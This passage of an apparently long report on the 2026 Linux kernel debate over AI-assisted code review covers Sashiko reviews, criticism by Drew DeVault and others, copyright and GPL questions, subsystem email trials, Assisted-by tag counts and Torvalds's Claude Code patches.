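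The maintainer of another open-source project described on Lemmy the effects of careless AI use. Someone had used an AI agent to file 70 security findings, which led to two fixes. One finding was a real problem, and while investigating another, which was mistaken, the maintainer noticed a different bug that the AI had missed. The other 68 were worthless. A few days later another person filed more than 60 reports, all duplicates, and a third person sent more duplicates the next week.

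Several people expected Torvalds to deal with any flood of bad patches himself. One Slashdot commenter wrote, "You can expect Linus to become loud, if someone submits crap." Torvalds would see only a small share of these patches, since other maintainers read most patches before he does. Another commenter doubted that contributors would keep checking their code as carefully after using LLMs for a long time.

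### Rejection on ethical grounds

The people who rejected Torvalds's position outright thought AI's harm outweighed its benefit, though most did not dispute that it can find bugs. One compared LLMs to asbestos, an excellent insulator that people stopped using because it causes cancer. Others listed environmental damage, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the loss of programming skills. A Slashdot commenter said AI-written code might infringe copyright in Europe, even if American law permits it.

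Another Lemmy user replied to the asbestos comparison that these harms came from the way companies build and sell LLMs. Developers, the user argued, could train smaller models on code whose owners had given permission and run them on cleaner power. The two disagreed about whether anyone can separate the tool from the industry that makes it. Such an alternative was still hypothetical for the kernel in July, because Sashiko's public service ran on Google's proprietary model at Google's expense.

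That funding led many critics to question Torvalds's motives, as Tesio had. A Tom's Hardware reader wrote that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon paid Torvalds and had obviously "had a word" with him. A Slashdot commenter claimed that five of the Linux Foundation's top funders were selling LLMs. Windows Central, by contrast, praised Torvalds and described him as having no business interests to push, unlike Microsoft. Neither side produced evidence of what had influenced him. In the thread that ZILtoid1991 started, a reader who found Tesio's message eye-opening still asked whether Torvalds had no opinions of his own.

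The mockery continued into August. When Jakub Kicinski thanked Meta on August 18 for paying for AI reviews of networking patches, David Gerard, a writer critical of the AI industry, posted a verse about how nobody needs to bribe a kernel developer. One reply compared Meta's help to a protection racket, saying that the companies responsible for the slop were now supplying the remedy.

### Departures and forks

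No one is publicly known to have stopped contributing to the kernel or forked it because of the email. Tesio's message comes closest to a departure. A commenter in ZILtoid1991's thread thought it "sounds like a goodbye", but was guessing from its tone.

The contributor figures show no sign of a large walkout either. Linux 7.3, which took in its new features in August, had 2,214 developers who had contributed before, compared with 1,808 in version 6.19 eight months earlier. A few experienced people could easily have left without noticeably changing these totals. The totals also don't show how many developers stayed but stopped reviewing, or how many people decided not to start contributing.

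A few forum users talked about moving to another operating system. One joked about switching to BSD. Another was interested in eventually using GNU Hurd, a free kernel in development for more than 35 years, but had already disliked Torvalds's manner and his views on licensing. Both were talking about what they would run on their own computers, so the kernel would not lose a developer if they switched.

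Supporters of Torvalds's suggestion to fork the kernel cited LibreOffice, a successful fork of the office suite OpenOffice.org. Others thought it unrealistic to tell people to fork a project whose foundation receives millions from technology companies, when even a single driver is hard to maintain outside the official kernel. Windows Central pointed out that plenty of custom kernels already exist. However, most of those depend on regular updates from the mainline kernel and would receive its AI-assisted patches too.

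## Arguments against Torvalds's position and how well they hold

The free-software developer Drew DeVault makes the fullest case against Torvalds's position in an essay published on July 23, nine days after the email. He thinks Torvalds was wrong to rule out every non-technical reason. His case doesn't depend on AI being useless, and he is willing to believe that Sashiko's reviews offer a lot of good insights. He also argues that nobody could realistically fork the kernel over AI, and nobody had publicly done so when the essay appeared.

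### Whether anyone could fork the kernel

DeVault thinks "fork it" is not a real alternative, because a fork would need people who understand the code, money to pay them, and a way to keep up with the mainline. Torvalds has given this sort of answer before. When someone suggested a public poll on the kernel's licence in September 2006, Torvalds (2006) told them to "go write your own kernel" and then poll which was more popular.

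The figures mostly support DeVault. On November 1, 2026, the kernel source had 41.6 million lines, about 31.4 million of them code, according to a count that Slashdot quoted. The merge window for 7.4 had added nearly half a million lines of code in two weeks. Version 7.3 had 18,765 commits, or about 300 a day over a nine-week cycle. A fork's developers would have to decide which commits to take, and every commit they skipped would make later ones harder to apply.

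They would also need a lot of people. Corbet (2026) counted 2,362 developers and 225 known employers behind the 7.0 release in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*. The most active developer, Krzysztof Kozlowski, who is one of Sashiko's harshest critics, contributed 191 commits, or 1.3 percent of the total. Intel, the largest known employer, accounted for only 10.8 percent.

Another obstacle is that developers change the kernel's internal interfaces whenever they find a better design. These interfaces are the functions and data structures that one part of the kernel uses to work with another. Kroah-Hartman's *The Linux Kernel Driver Interface* gives the example of USB, whose interfaces developers had reworked at least three times, partly to make devices faster and to fix deadlocks. Whoever changes an interface also updates all the mainline code that uses it, but doesn't do this for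 code outside the mainline. If a fork split off at 7.2 and the mainline changed its USB interface in 7.4, a USB driver written for 7.5 might not even compile on the fork until someone adapted it.

DeVault goes further and says that making forks difficult is an "explicitly cited reason" for this instability. Kroah-Hartman's document does not support that claim, and gives other reasons, such as fixing security holes and deleting unused code. But he does use the difficulty of maintaining a separate driver to persuade people to put their drivers in the mainline, so kernel developers know about this effect and use it.

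Kroah-Hartman also notes in the same document that the interface between the kernel and ordinary programs is very stable. He had programs from before Linux 1.0 that still ran on the latest kernels at the time. An independent fork could therefore keep running existing software for years. It would fall behind on new hardware and security fixes first.

Some forks last by following the mainline, as Android's kernel does. Linux-libre also follows it, removing proprietary firmware and the code that prompts users to install it, and keeping nearly everything else. An AI-free fork could not easily use the same method, because AI-assisted code is much harder to recognise than a block of firmware. Corbet found only 31 commits with an Assisted-by tag in version 7.0, and wrote that many contributors were leaving the tag out. Removing the tagged commits would leave the untagged AI-assisted code in place,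 and would break later changes that depended on the removed commits.

A fork that followed the mainline could still spare its own contributors Sashiko's emails, since it would have its own mailing lists. But their patches would reach most Linux users only if somebody submitted them to the mainline, where Sashiko might review them anyway.

In March 2026, Dave Hansen used some of the same facts that discourage DeVault to play down a different hypothetical fork. He wrote that the fork would begin with a gigantic code base and "effectively zero people to work on it", and that the mainline had already survived quite a few forks.

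DeVault is right about individuals and small groups. The right to fork does restrain Torvalds in one respect, because several hundred maintainers and their employers could leave together if he made a decision they couldn't accept. The critics of AI have nothing like that support, so telling them to "fork it" amounts to telling them that they have lost. This doesn't oblige the project to do what they ask, but it supports DeVault's more modest conclusion that people are right to petition the mainline before attempting a fork.

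### The argument over GPLv3

DeVault calls Torvalds's appeal to technical merit "disingenuous and hypocritical". He argues that choosing GPLv2 was a political act, because the licence pressures companies to contribute their changes. He also argues that Torvalds used moral arguments when he refused to adopt version 3, which Torvalds's emails from 2006 and 2007 confirm.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, was then drafting GPLv3, partly to stop a practice named after TiVo, whose video recorders ran Linux. TiVo supplied the source code as GPLv2 required, but its recorders would start only a kernel that the company had signed with a secret key, so owners could not run modified versions on their own machines. GPLv3 requires the makers of consumer devices to provide whatever owners need to install a modified version.

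In January 2006 Torvalds called it "insane" to make people hand over their private signing keys, and wrote that "Conversion isn't going to happen." Ten other kernel developers, including Andrew Morton and Greg Kroah-Hartman, wrote as maintainers to oppose the second draft of GPLv3 in *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3* (Bottomley, Carvalho Chehab and colleagues, 2006). They predicted that the licence would lead to the "Balkanization" of open source, in a passage quoted in *Linux Kernel Developers' Position on GPLv3* (diegocgteleline.es, 2006).

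Torvalds gave his fullest explanation on June 18, 2007, when he wrote that asking only for software in return was "literally my personal 'moral choice'". He felt he had the moral authority to ask for people's modifications to the kernel, because he had started it and they had only improved it. But he did not feel entitled to access hardware that somebody else had designed, and he added that he did not like to control people.

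He also objected on technical grounds that GPLv3 would favour a worse design, because a manufacturer could comply by putting the software in read-only memory, which nobody can update, instead of in rewritable flash memory. But he presented this as one of three independent reasons, and gave the moral one first.

Torvalds's moral choice of licence binds every company that ships the kernel and every developer who contributes to it, so it was not only a personal matter. In July 2026 he told Laurent Pinchart that without technical reasons "you don't have reasons", which does not fit the history of one of the project's most important decisions.

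The charge of hypocrisy is less convincing, because Torvalds had taken much the same view of ethics 19 years earlier. On June 20, 2007, in reply to a similar accusation, he wrote that morals are about personal choices and that "You cannot force others to a certain moral standpoint." He said that preferring GPLv3 was a fine choice, and that the hypocrites were people who argued for it in the name of freedom while denying him the freedom to choose. He had also contrasted himself with the FSF's founder, Richard Stallman, writing that he was not out to "improve the world". He objected in 2007 to telling hardware makers what to build, much as he objected in 2026 to people telling other developers which tools to use.

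This principle works best when one person's choice does not affect others. In the Sashiko dispute, a maintainer wants to send unchecked AI comments and an author does not want to sort through them. Both can say they are only asking for control over their own work. Torvalds's 2007 emails include the rule "Do unto others", which might even favour the author, but they do not settle whose choice should prevail.

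Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, once asked why Linux was different from BSD if Linux was not about ethics. (BSD is a family of free operating systems whose licence lets companies keep their changes secret.) Torvalds had a practical answer. On June 13, 2007, he called GPLv2 a "tit-for-tat" licence, which people and companies could use without accepting the FSF's philosophy. Whether such a rule is political depends on the definition. As DeVault points out, it tries to influence how other people behave, but its aim is to get improvements to the kernel, not to reform the software industry.

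DeVault also cites bcachefs, a filesystem he considers technically excellent but whose place in the kernel suffered because its developer got on badly with other people. Torvalds could reply that those disputes were largely about the developer sending new features when the mainline should receive only fixes, and that doing so affects the quality of a release. Bcachefs is therefore weaker evidence than the licence.

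### Energy, hardware prices and jobs

Even if ethical reasons can count, the critics still have to show that theirs are good. DeVault relies mostly on the harm AI does to people who neither sell nor use it. He argues that AI companies are raising the price of consumer hardware, so a growing number of people cannot afford a computer and would not benefit from a better kernel. He also blames the companies for using fossil fuels and fresh water, making electricity more expensive, and pushing people out of work.

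These are objections to the AI industry as a whole, and reviewing kernel patches is a tiny part of its business. DeVault asks how many tons of carbon dioxide a better review is worth, but does not estimate how much a review produces. The price of a review gives a rough upper limit on the electricity it uses. Zhou and colleagues paid about ten cents per review in their test of Sashiko. If electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour and the provider does not sell at a loss, a review uses at most one kilowatt-hour.

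Reviewing all 18,765 commits in Linux 7.3 once would use at most 18,765 kilowatt-hours. Even if all of this electricity came from coal, at about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would emit about 19 tonnes. If the public service used ten times as much energy, the limit would be about 190 tonnes per release.

For comparison, a return flight across the Atlantic emits roughly a tonne per passenger, and kernel developers regularly fly to conferences. Vaughan-Nichols mentions that Torvalds spent the week before the 7.3 release at a conference in Prague. The true figure for the reviews is probably well below the upper limit, since electricity is only part of the price and most power is cleaner than coal. The estimate leaves out making the chips and training the model, but Google would have trained Gemini whether or not the kernel project used it.

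DeVault also links AI to some harms too directly. He mentions heat waves above 50°C in India and tens of thousands of deaths. Those temperatures reflect more than a century of accumulated emissions, so a few years of rapid growth in AI can account for very little of them. New emissions mainly affect future heat. A data centre in Virginia also doesn't compete for electricity with an air conditioner in Delhi, although a data centre in India might.

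Sashiko is a poor example of AI taking people's jobs. The kernel project has too few reviewers, and nobody in the dispute identified a reviewer who had lost paid work because of it. The argument about hardware prices doesn't apply well to Sashiko either. AI companies may well be making memory chips and graphics cards more expensive, but if the kernel developers gave up Sashiko, they would save far too little computing to affect those prices.

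DeVault has a better argument that does not depend on how much electricity the kernel uses. He says Linux lends its influence to the companies that make these tools, and that they will cite Torvalds's support in boardrooms and meetings with governments. An endorsement by Torvalds could affect many decisions outside the kernel. Some executives will probably quote him, and they may leave out the parts of the email that are less flattering to AI.

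It is less clear what Torvalds should do about this. If AI review finds real bugs, it is unreasonable to expect him to deny it because a company might quote him. He could state the costs as clearly as the benefits. He mentioned some of the costs to maintainers but did not discuss costs to anyone else. DeVault's argument gives the project a reason to prefer smaller models and avoid pointless repeat reviews, but not a strong reason to stop reviewing patches with AI, unless one thinks that any cooperation with these companies, however small, is wrong.

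### Copyright

Copyright matters much more for some uses of AI than for others. Ts'o argued on April 3, 2026 that developers could safely ignore it when an LLM only reviewed code. But he wrote that if they pasted AI-generated text into the kernel's documentation, the copyright status of that text would be "not well defined".

Ts'o described two separate problems. First, nobody may own the text. He wrote that, according to the European Commission, LLM output can't be copyrighted because no human created it, although a person's changes to it may be. He thought this applied only in Europe, but American law also requires a human author. Second, the text may belong to somebody else. Ts'o cited researchers who had extracted 96 percent of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and suggested that, with the right prompt, a model might likewise reproduce a paragraph from a published book about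 Linux.

His solution was to let the LLM list what the documentation lacked and have a person write the missing text from scratch. He added that he was not a lawyer. Lorenzo Stoakes replied within minutes that he did not think anyone was proposing AI-written documentation, and that he had recently rejected some. Stoakes made a similar distinction, but based on quality. He considered LLMs good at finding bugs but called the code they wrote "god-awful".

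A more general complaint reached the linux-kernel list on May 13, and Ellie (2026) repeated it with new arguments on June 10 in *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*. Some people had suggested that kernel developers used LLMs mainly to adapt existing patches to older kernels, so nothing new could enter the code. Ellie replied that news reports described new AI-written code, that the kernel's rules did not limit LLMs to adapting old code, and that a model might copy from its training data even when rewriting existing code. Ellie concluded that the kernel was taking in "snippets from unknown sources of unknown licensing at an increasing rate".

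The number of AI-assisted commits was rising. When 7.0 was released in April, Corbet found 31 commits with an Assisted-by tag in it and 105 among the more than 12,000 waiting for the next version. But Ellie did not identify any copied snippet in the kernel in the June message. The Harry Potter result is also a poor guide to how often copying happens by accident, since those researchers were deliberately trying to recover a very famous text.

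The copyright risk depends on the patch. A typical AI-assisted fix might add one missing check, which can be written in only a few ways in C. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a very short fix often contains little that copyright can protect. A new 3,000-line driver is more of a concern because it can be written in many more ways, and the submitter has more text to compare with code they have probably never seen.

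The Linux Foundation notes in its guidance that some AI tools can suppress output that resembles third-party material, or flag it and show the material's licence. These features give honest contributors some help, but the company that supplies the tool decides what counts as similar.

The kernel's rules make contributors' duties fairly clear, but the Software Freedom Conservancy noted in June that the courts have not yet settled many of the questions about copied training data. Nobody can therefore promise a contributor that fulfilling those duties is enough.

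Copyright could also create a problem for the GPL. Brauner (2026), in *LLM based rewrites*, worried about people using an LLM to rewrite an entire program and releasing the result under a different licence. They present this as a clean-room implementation, in which programmers who have never seen the original write a replacement from a description of what it does. The comparison is doubtful if the LLM was trained on the original. Brauner cited chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, as an example of such an attempt.

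Hansen replied that a rewritten kernel would have no developers, which makes a complete replacement unlikely. Someone could still rewrite a single useful part and use it in a proprietary product. Machine-written code with no copyright owner would cause a related problem, because the GPL can only set conditions on code that somebody owns. Torvalds valued GPLv2 because it made companies give their changes back, so he would have reason to worry if AI made that obligation easy to avoid.

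This counts against calling AI "just a tool" when deciding whether to accept a large piece of AI-written code, since an editor or compiler does not normally insert someone else's work. It does not count against Sashiko's comments.

### Authors' choice and Google's role

DeVault explains why Sashiko caused more trouble than AI-written patches had. Developers who disliked AI could previously choose not to use it, but he writes that there is now a "growing expectation" that contributors will have to respond to AI-generated feedback. This directly answers Torvalds's claim that nobody is forcing anyone to use AI.

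Torvalds's defenders can reply that patch authors have never chosen their reviewers. Authors have to answer human reviewers' mistaken comments too, and may not ignore a real bug because of who found it. On the KVM list, authors did not even have to answer Sashiko unless a maintainer told them to. Reading an AI system's report is also different from using the system.

That reply works for a real bug that a maintainer asks the author to fix. It is less persuasive when the author has to read ten comments to find the ones that matter, because the author is then helping to operate the tool. It is also less persuasive if a maintainer expects people to run Sashiko on their own computers before posting a patch, because a developer who objects to AI on ethical grounds would have to use it or risk a worse reception.

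Torvalds's other alternative, to "just walk away", is also harder than it sounds. According to Corbet's figures, only 4.2 percent of commits in Linux 7.0 came from developers known to be working without an employer, and another 11.7 percent came from people whose employer he could not identify. Most of the rest were probably paid work, and a paid developer who walked away might need a new job.

Maintainers could accommodate objectors without changing the rules for everyone else. Checking the ten comments in the earlier hypothetical review took the maintainer an hour, which would be manageable for one objector's patch. A maintainer might still fear that people would claim an ethical objection just to have their reviews checked. Even so, objectors have a reasonable case for an exemption. A general ban on unchecked reviews would need stronger evidence, showing that such reviews waste time overall.

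The reviews also depend on Google, which supplies the model and pays for the public service. Google's developers wrote 7.5 percent of the commits in Linux 7.0, and the company's model also comments on competitors' patches. Nobody in the dispute showed that Gemini treats those patches differently, and patch authors can check its comments against public code.

Other companies could afford to take over the funding, so Google's control of the model is probably the more serious problem. Google can change Gemini, and the kernel developers cannot inspect the new version or keep the old one running. If a new version missed more bugs, maintainers would get fewer comments and might conclude that patches were improving.

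## AI review in kernel subsystems after the email

By the end of August 2026, the media developers had moved Sashiko's reviews off their main mailing list. Developers on linux-mtd, the flash memory list, had tried something close to Pinchart's rule and agreed to drop it. Torvalds's email had left both groups free to decide.

### The media subsystem

The media developers already had another place for the reviews. On June 25, less than three weeks before Torvalds's email, LinuxTV announced a separate mailing list for the subsystem's test bots to reduce traffic on linux-media. Anyone who wanted the bots' results could subscribe.

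Sashiko briefly emailed its reviews to linux-media but had stopped by July 24. Jai Luthra explained to Tarang Raval, the author of a patch series for a camera sensor, that people who wanted the reviews now had to join the bots' list. Luthra cited an announcement that Mauro Carvalho Chehab had sent two days earlier, and added that the reviews were also on Sashiko's website. Luthra did not mention Patchwork, so the connection that started the July argument had apparently not become a way for authors to read reviews.

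Raval had asked because no email from Sashiko had arrived for any patch in the series or for another recent patch, which seemed strange. Luthra replied with a link to Sashiko's page for one of Raval's patch sets. Raval was expecting the reviews, whereas Pinchart had spoken for authors who did not want them.

This arrangement lets authors avoid the emails by not subscribing, a choice they lacked in May. Unlike Pinchart's rule, it doesn't require anyone to check the comments before subscribers read them. It also spares maintainers the extra work that Gushchin objected to. But an author who hasn't heard of the list may take silence to mean that Sashiko found nothing wrong.

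The separate list deals with Chehab's complaint in May about the number of emails, but makes it less likely that authors will take every bot's reports into account, as he wanted. A maintainer who reads about a serious bug on the separate list can still raise it on linux-media, and would then be following Pinchart's rule voluntarily.

### How the linux-mtd trial began

Miquel Raynal suggested on June 24 that Sashiko cover linux-mtd. The developers had little time for reviewing, and they were already reading Sashiko's comments on patches also sent to other lists. Raynal did not want them to follow every recommendation or require a clean report before merging a patch.

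Pratyush Yadav replied that Sashiko was good at catching bugs that are very hard for people to see. He said it was weaker on design, "so we aren't out of a job just yet". The October test by Zhou and colleagues suggests the same.

Raynal had thought of adding instructions for the subsystem later, such as a reminder to include a required record when adding support for a new chip. Yadav advised against special prompts unless Sashiko kept making the same mistake, because prompts go out of date and newer models need less guidance. Yadav would make an exception for things an LLM cannot learn from the code, such as a known problem in a situation the developers do not support.

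The group then had to choose the email settings. On June 29, Raynal asked who should receive the reviews, whether to set an embargo (presumably a delay before sending them), and whether Sashiko should send an email even when it found no problems. He favoured replying to everyone in the patch's thread, but Walle wanted the reviews to go only to the maintainers, who would pass on the useful comments. Takahiro Kuwano of Infineon leaned towards Walle's option on July 9.

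On July 17, three days after Torvalds's email, Raynal sent the list a link to a pull request that would enable Sashiko for linux-mtd. He had described the arrangement as experimental and open to discussion "at any time". The maintainers would get the reviews first, for the practical reason Walle had given.

### Raynal's assessment

On August 25, less than six weeks later, Raynal reported being "partially satisfied". Raynal wrote that Sashiko had produced many interesting findings and was "worth enabling for sure". Most were correct, though not always important enough to justify another version of the patch.

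Raynal had two complaints about Sashiko itself. Users could not mark a finding as a hallucination to stop Sashiko from repeating it, and Sashiko flagged problems already in the code at the same level as new ones.

Raynal's other complaints were about the settings. Whenever Sashiko found something that needed fixing, Raynal had to check it, copy it and paste it into an email, which took extra time. Raynal also got reviews of patches that nobody had sent him, such as those for JFFS2, a filesystem for flash memory.

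Raynal proposed that Sashiko behave like a regular reviewer and reply to everyone on the original email, including the author. This would end the copying and pasting. It would also stop the unwanted reviews, because the bot would write to the people on each patch instead of a fixed list of maintainers.

Walle, who had also noticed the unwanted reviews, agreed about half an hour later and wrote, "Let's see how patch submitters will react." Kuwano, who like Walle had preferred in July to send the reviews only to maintainers, agreed on August 27. The discussion appears to end there, without a report on how submitters reacted.

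### What the trial says about Pinchart's rule

The trial supports Gushchin's main argument. Three developers who found the reviews useful chose to stop filtering them, Raynal because of the time it took. None of the three mentioned Torvalds's email or an ethical objection to AI.

But Gushchin had also predicted that compulsory checking would prevent Sashiko from helping maintainers, and this did not happen. Raynal found the reviews worth having even while checking them by hand. Some of the work was also clerical, such as copying findings. In July, Walle had suggested that maintainers could link to a finding on the website instead, which should be quicker. A button that forwards the finding to the author would be quicker still, though the maintainer would have to check the finding either way.

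The result fits the earlier example of a review with ten comments, where having a maintainer check them saved time only if more than three were false. Raynal's "most of the findings are correct" suggests that a smaller share were false, but it could also describe six correct findings and four false ones, in which case the filter might have saved authors more time than it took Raynal. The people doing the filtering decided to drop it before they had heard from authors.

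Raynal's experience also shows something the example left out, that a comment can be correct and still not be worth acting on. If such a comment goes straight to a newcomer, they may post a new version of the patch just to satisfy the bot, and the maintainer then has to read it. Under the new settings, the maintainers at least receive the same email as the author, so they can tell the author not to bother.

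In May, Krummrich had doubted that reviewers would notice comments copied only to a mailing list, but a reply to everyone reaches them directly. Gushchin wrote the same month that Sashiko could reply to all, but that this might cause friction with "some very vocal anti-AI folks in the community".

### Other subsystems

Linux-mtd, like at least one other subsystem, started with a small group of recipients and later added more. The table compares it with the media subsystem and with three others that made their choices in May.

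| Subsystem | Who received the reviews at first | Who received them after the change |
|---|---|---|
| ext4 | The author and Ts'o | The whole ext4 list as well |
| KVM | Nobody by email; the reviews were on the website | The author, with a copy to the list |
| linux-mtd | The maintainers | Everyone on the original email, as agreed in August |
| Media | The linux-media list, briefly | People who join the bots' list |
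| Devicetree | A list of recipients that included Kozlowski | The same list without Kozlowski |

Each subsystem still makes its own choice, as Gushchin had intended. Pinchart's rule has not spread among these five. Linux-mtd worked roughly that way for a few weeks before its developers chose to send authors everything. The media developers addressed Pinchart's concern differently, and authors there now get AI reviews only if they ask for them.

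The subsystems differ less on whether authors must answer AI review comments. Neither linux-mtd nor KVM generally required it, and other subsystems had not adopted Morton's stricter condition for memory management. An author may still feel obliged to answer a comment if the maintainer has also received it.

Because Meta also pays for AI reviews in networking, as Posch reports, the maintainers there do not depend entirely on Google and Gemini.

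It isn't always clear whose choice should count. When Christopherson was trying to enable the emails for KVM, the discussion turned to what would happen if the developers of one part of a subsystem wanted them but the maintainers above them did not. Christopherson suggested sending an email only if every level agreed, but thought getting the reviews only some of the time would be "pretty darn annoying". The KVM maintainers avoided the problem by agreeing among themselves.

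Raynal's unwanted JFFS2 reviews were a smaller version of the same problem. According to its documentation for version 0.2.5, Sashiko identifies an emailed patch's subsystem from the recipients. A JFFS2 patch sent to linux-mtd therefore probably counts as a linux-mtd patch, even if Raynal has nothing to do with that filesystem.

Any rule that gives maintainers more to check also depends on having enough maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes the departing reviewer as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". The reviewer was complaining about AI-written patches, not Sashiko's comments, but losing reviewers for either reason leaves a subsystem with fewer people to check a bot's findings.

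### False findings, old bugs and minor comments

Since the May dispute over Reviewed-by tags, the plan had been for Sashiko to report a clean review in an ordinary sentence. Raynal and Walle leaned towards having it send these messages to linux-mtd. The messages would also be useful in the media subsystem, where Raval could not tell a clean review from a missing one.

Raynal's two complaints about Sashiko were harder to deal with. The documentation for version 0.2.5, from August, includes an address for replies to reviews and an invitation to report bugs and discuss prompts. It does not describe a way to dismiss a finding permanently. Because Sashiko's findings vary between runs, a false one may disappear from the next review without anyone correcting it, or come back after the author has explained why it is wrong.

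Developers can correct a repeated mistake by proposing a change to the subsystem's prompt in Sashiko's own repository. This suits exceptions like the one Yadav described, where the code alone doesn't show that developers chose to leave something unsupported, but it is a lot of work for a single hallucination. Gushchin's plan to have the system analyse email replies would be much easier for developers. Raynal's complaint suggests that this was not yet working in August, or at least not in a way maintainers could notice.

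Reports of old bugs are a different problem, because they may be correct. The author of a small fix may not know the surrounding code well enough to repair a years-old bug, and the maintainer may not want the repair in the same patch. Version 0.2.5 estimates each problem's severity, but its documentation lists no separate category for problems the patch did not cause. A serious old bug can therefore appear above a minor new one, although the author is responsible only for the new one.

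Some developers fix what Sashiko finds in existing drivers. *Linux-Kernel Archive By Subject* (2026), an index of messages from early July, lists a four-patch series called "gpio: mt7621: address Sashiko complains and other cleanups". A reply to the series is marked "(subset)", which maintainers normally use when they have accepted some of the patches. The complaints led to code that a maintainer wanted, but also added four patches to review.

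Filtering by severity might help with findings that are correct but not worth another version of the patch. In March, Gushchin had considered emailing only reviews that reported critical or high-severity bugs, such as memory corruption or a crash of the whole kernel. Another idea was to send every review to the author but copy the maintainers only on the serious ones. That would save maintainers time but leave authors to deal with the minor comments on their own, which is what Pinchart objected to.

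Raynal did not offer linux-mtd the option of a severity threshold. Nobody in that trial counted the findings or measured how long they took to check. A count would have helped other maintainers, especially if it had separated false findings from correct ones that Raynal chose not to forward.

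## AI disclosure rules and AI-written fixes, September to December 2026

Kernel developers had no reliable count of AI-written patches. The Assisted-by tag was meant to show which patches an AI tool had helped with, but so many people left it out that senior developers agreed in October 2026 to stop asking for it. Torvalds supported the change and within days published kernel patches that an AI had largely written under his direction.

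### The size of Linux 7.3-rc2

A second release candidate is usually small, because the merge window has closed and testers have not yet reported many bugs. Torvalds released 7.3-rc2 on September 6 and called it "full fat". He saw nothing odd in it and thought the size might be random. "But we'll obviously all blame it on AI," he wrote, with a winking emoticon, because AI is "an easy thing to blame" whether or not it is the cause. According to Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, he had made the same suggestion a month earlier without the wink.

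Constantin counted 615 commits from 292 contributors in the announcement. Torvalds mentioned a pull request that had missed the merge window, but thought it was too small to explain the size of rc2. The AMD definitions that had made rc1 larger a week earlier could not explain it either.

Constantin argued that the Assisted-by tag made the question answerable and that nobody had published the number. A count would have helped, but it could not have fully answered the question. Some of the 615 commits might have been AI-assisted patches whose developers left out the tag. Others might have had the tag but would have existed without AI, because the developer had already fixed the bug and only wanted help with the description. And when an LLM finds a bug that a person then fixes by hand, the patch may have no tag even though AI is the reason it exists.

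### How many commits had the tag

The number of tagged commits was rising quickly. Jonathan Corbet's April figures, DeVault's count from July and LWN's count from October, which Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) repeats, give this picture:

| Commits examined | With an Assisted-by tag | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | 31 | about 14,700 |
| Waiting for the next version when 7.0 came out | 105 | more than 12,000 |
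| September 2025 to July 23, 2026 | just over 1,200 | no total given |
| Linux 7.3, up to rc7 | 1,884 | 18,533 |

About 10 percent of the 7.3 commits had the tag, compared with 0.2 percent in 7.0. Part of this increase must come from people learning about the rule, since the document that introduced it did not appear in a released kernel until April. DeVault also wrote that most of the tags he counted indicated help from an LLM, but the tag can also name older analysis tools.

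LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher than 10 percent. Graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed in October that roughly 90 percent of contributors used LLMs. The share of patches could be lower, because someone might use an LLM for only one patch in ten. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentioned at least one maintainer who removed disclosure tags before applying patches, so some tags never reached the kernel.

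With so many tags missing, a reviewer could learn very little from an untagged patch. Suppose an LLM had helped with half of the 18,533 commits, or about 9,270. Of these, 1,884 had the tag and roughly 7,380 did not, and those 7,380 would make up 44 percent of all untagged commits. Seeing no tag would therefore lower the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an LLM had helped only from 50 percent to 44 percent.

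### Torvalds's patches with Claude Code

Torvalds had begun using AI on the kernel himself. Rudra (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* that AI helped him fix a bug in Intel's Xe graphics driver in August. Brown reports that by September Torvalds was talking about using LLMs in his kernel work, and quotes him on Sparse, a code checker he had not really worked on for two decades.

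Torvalds's October patches were much more ambitious. The eight patches deal with a slowdown when many threads (tasks running at the same time) read the same file. He put them in a separate branch of his own repository, with "with-llm" in its name and no target release.

Linux normally serves such reads from the page cache, its in-memory copy of recently read data. The kernel must not reuse that memory while a thread is still copying from it, so each read raises a counter at the start and lowers it at the end. One thread can do this quickly, but processor cores have to take turns changing the same counter, so eight threads reading one file slow each other down. The kernel developer Matthew Wilcox had raised the problem in 2024 because of a customer's workload.

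Torvalds's patches let a thread copy the data without touching the counter. To make this safe, the kernel waits briefly before reusing memory that has left the cache, so that any thread still reading it can finish. The drawback is that some memory sits idle for a moment.

On Torvalds's laptop, with some security protections switched off, eight threads went from about 10 million reads per second to between 30 and 33 million. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* put a much larger gain in its headline, a factor of 23 in a synthetic test. Torvalds warned that "no real load" would show such figures. If a program spends 10 percent of its time on these reads, making them three times as fast shortens its total running time by about 7 percent, and making them 23 times as fast shortens it by less than 10 percent.

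The commit message credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the code, the test programs, a draft of the message, and the review that produced a list of known problems. Torvalds directed the work and ran the measurements. According to an LWN passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the project's use of AI, Torvalds also has the LLM end each session with a couple of hours of cleanup, including checking that the comments match the code. LWN argued that nobody could do that much work with a free service. At the 2025 summit, Shuah Khan had expressed concern about unequal access to such tools.

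On October 13 Torvalds submitted a version with ten patches. Reviewers found a race condition, a bug that appears only when two tasks run with unlucky timing, and raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes a report that Torvalds then handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. Early patches often have faults like these, but an AI review directed by Torvalds had not made the patches ready to merge.

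At a conference in Prague on October 9, Torvalds said that AI was improving the code but that the load on maintainers had become a real problem. He also said "I actually really like using AI" and that he used it for things he was bad at, such as giving his guitar-pedal program a more modern interface. The file-reading patches fit that description less well, since he knows this part of the kernel thoroughly and could judge what Claude Code gave him.

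In his commit message, Torvalds separated his own work from the AI's, which gave reviewers far more information than an Assisted-by tag would have. Several developers had been asking for that kind of information since the summer.

### The July argument about the tag

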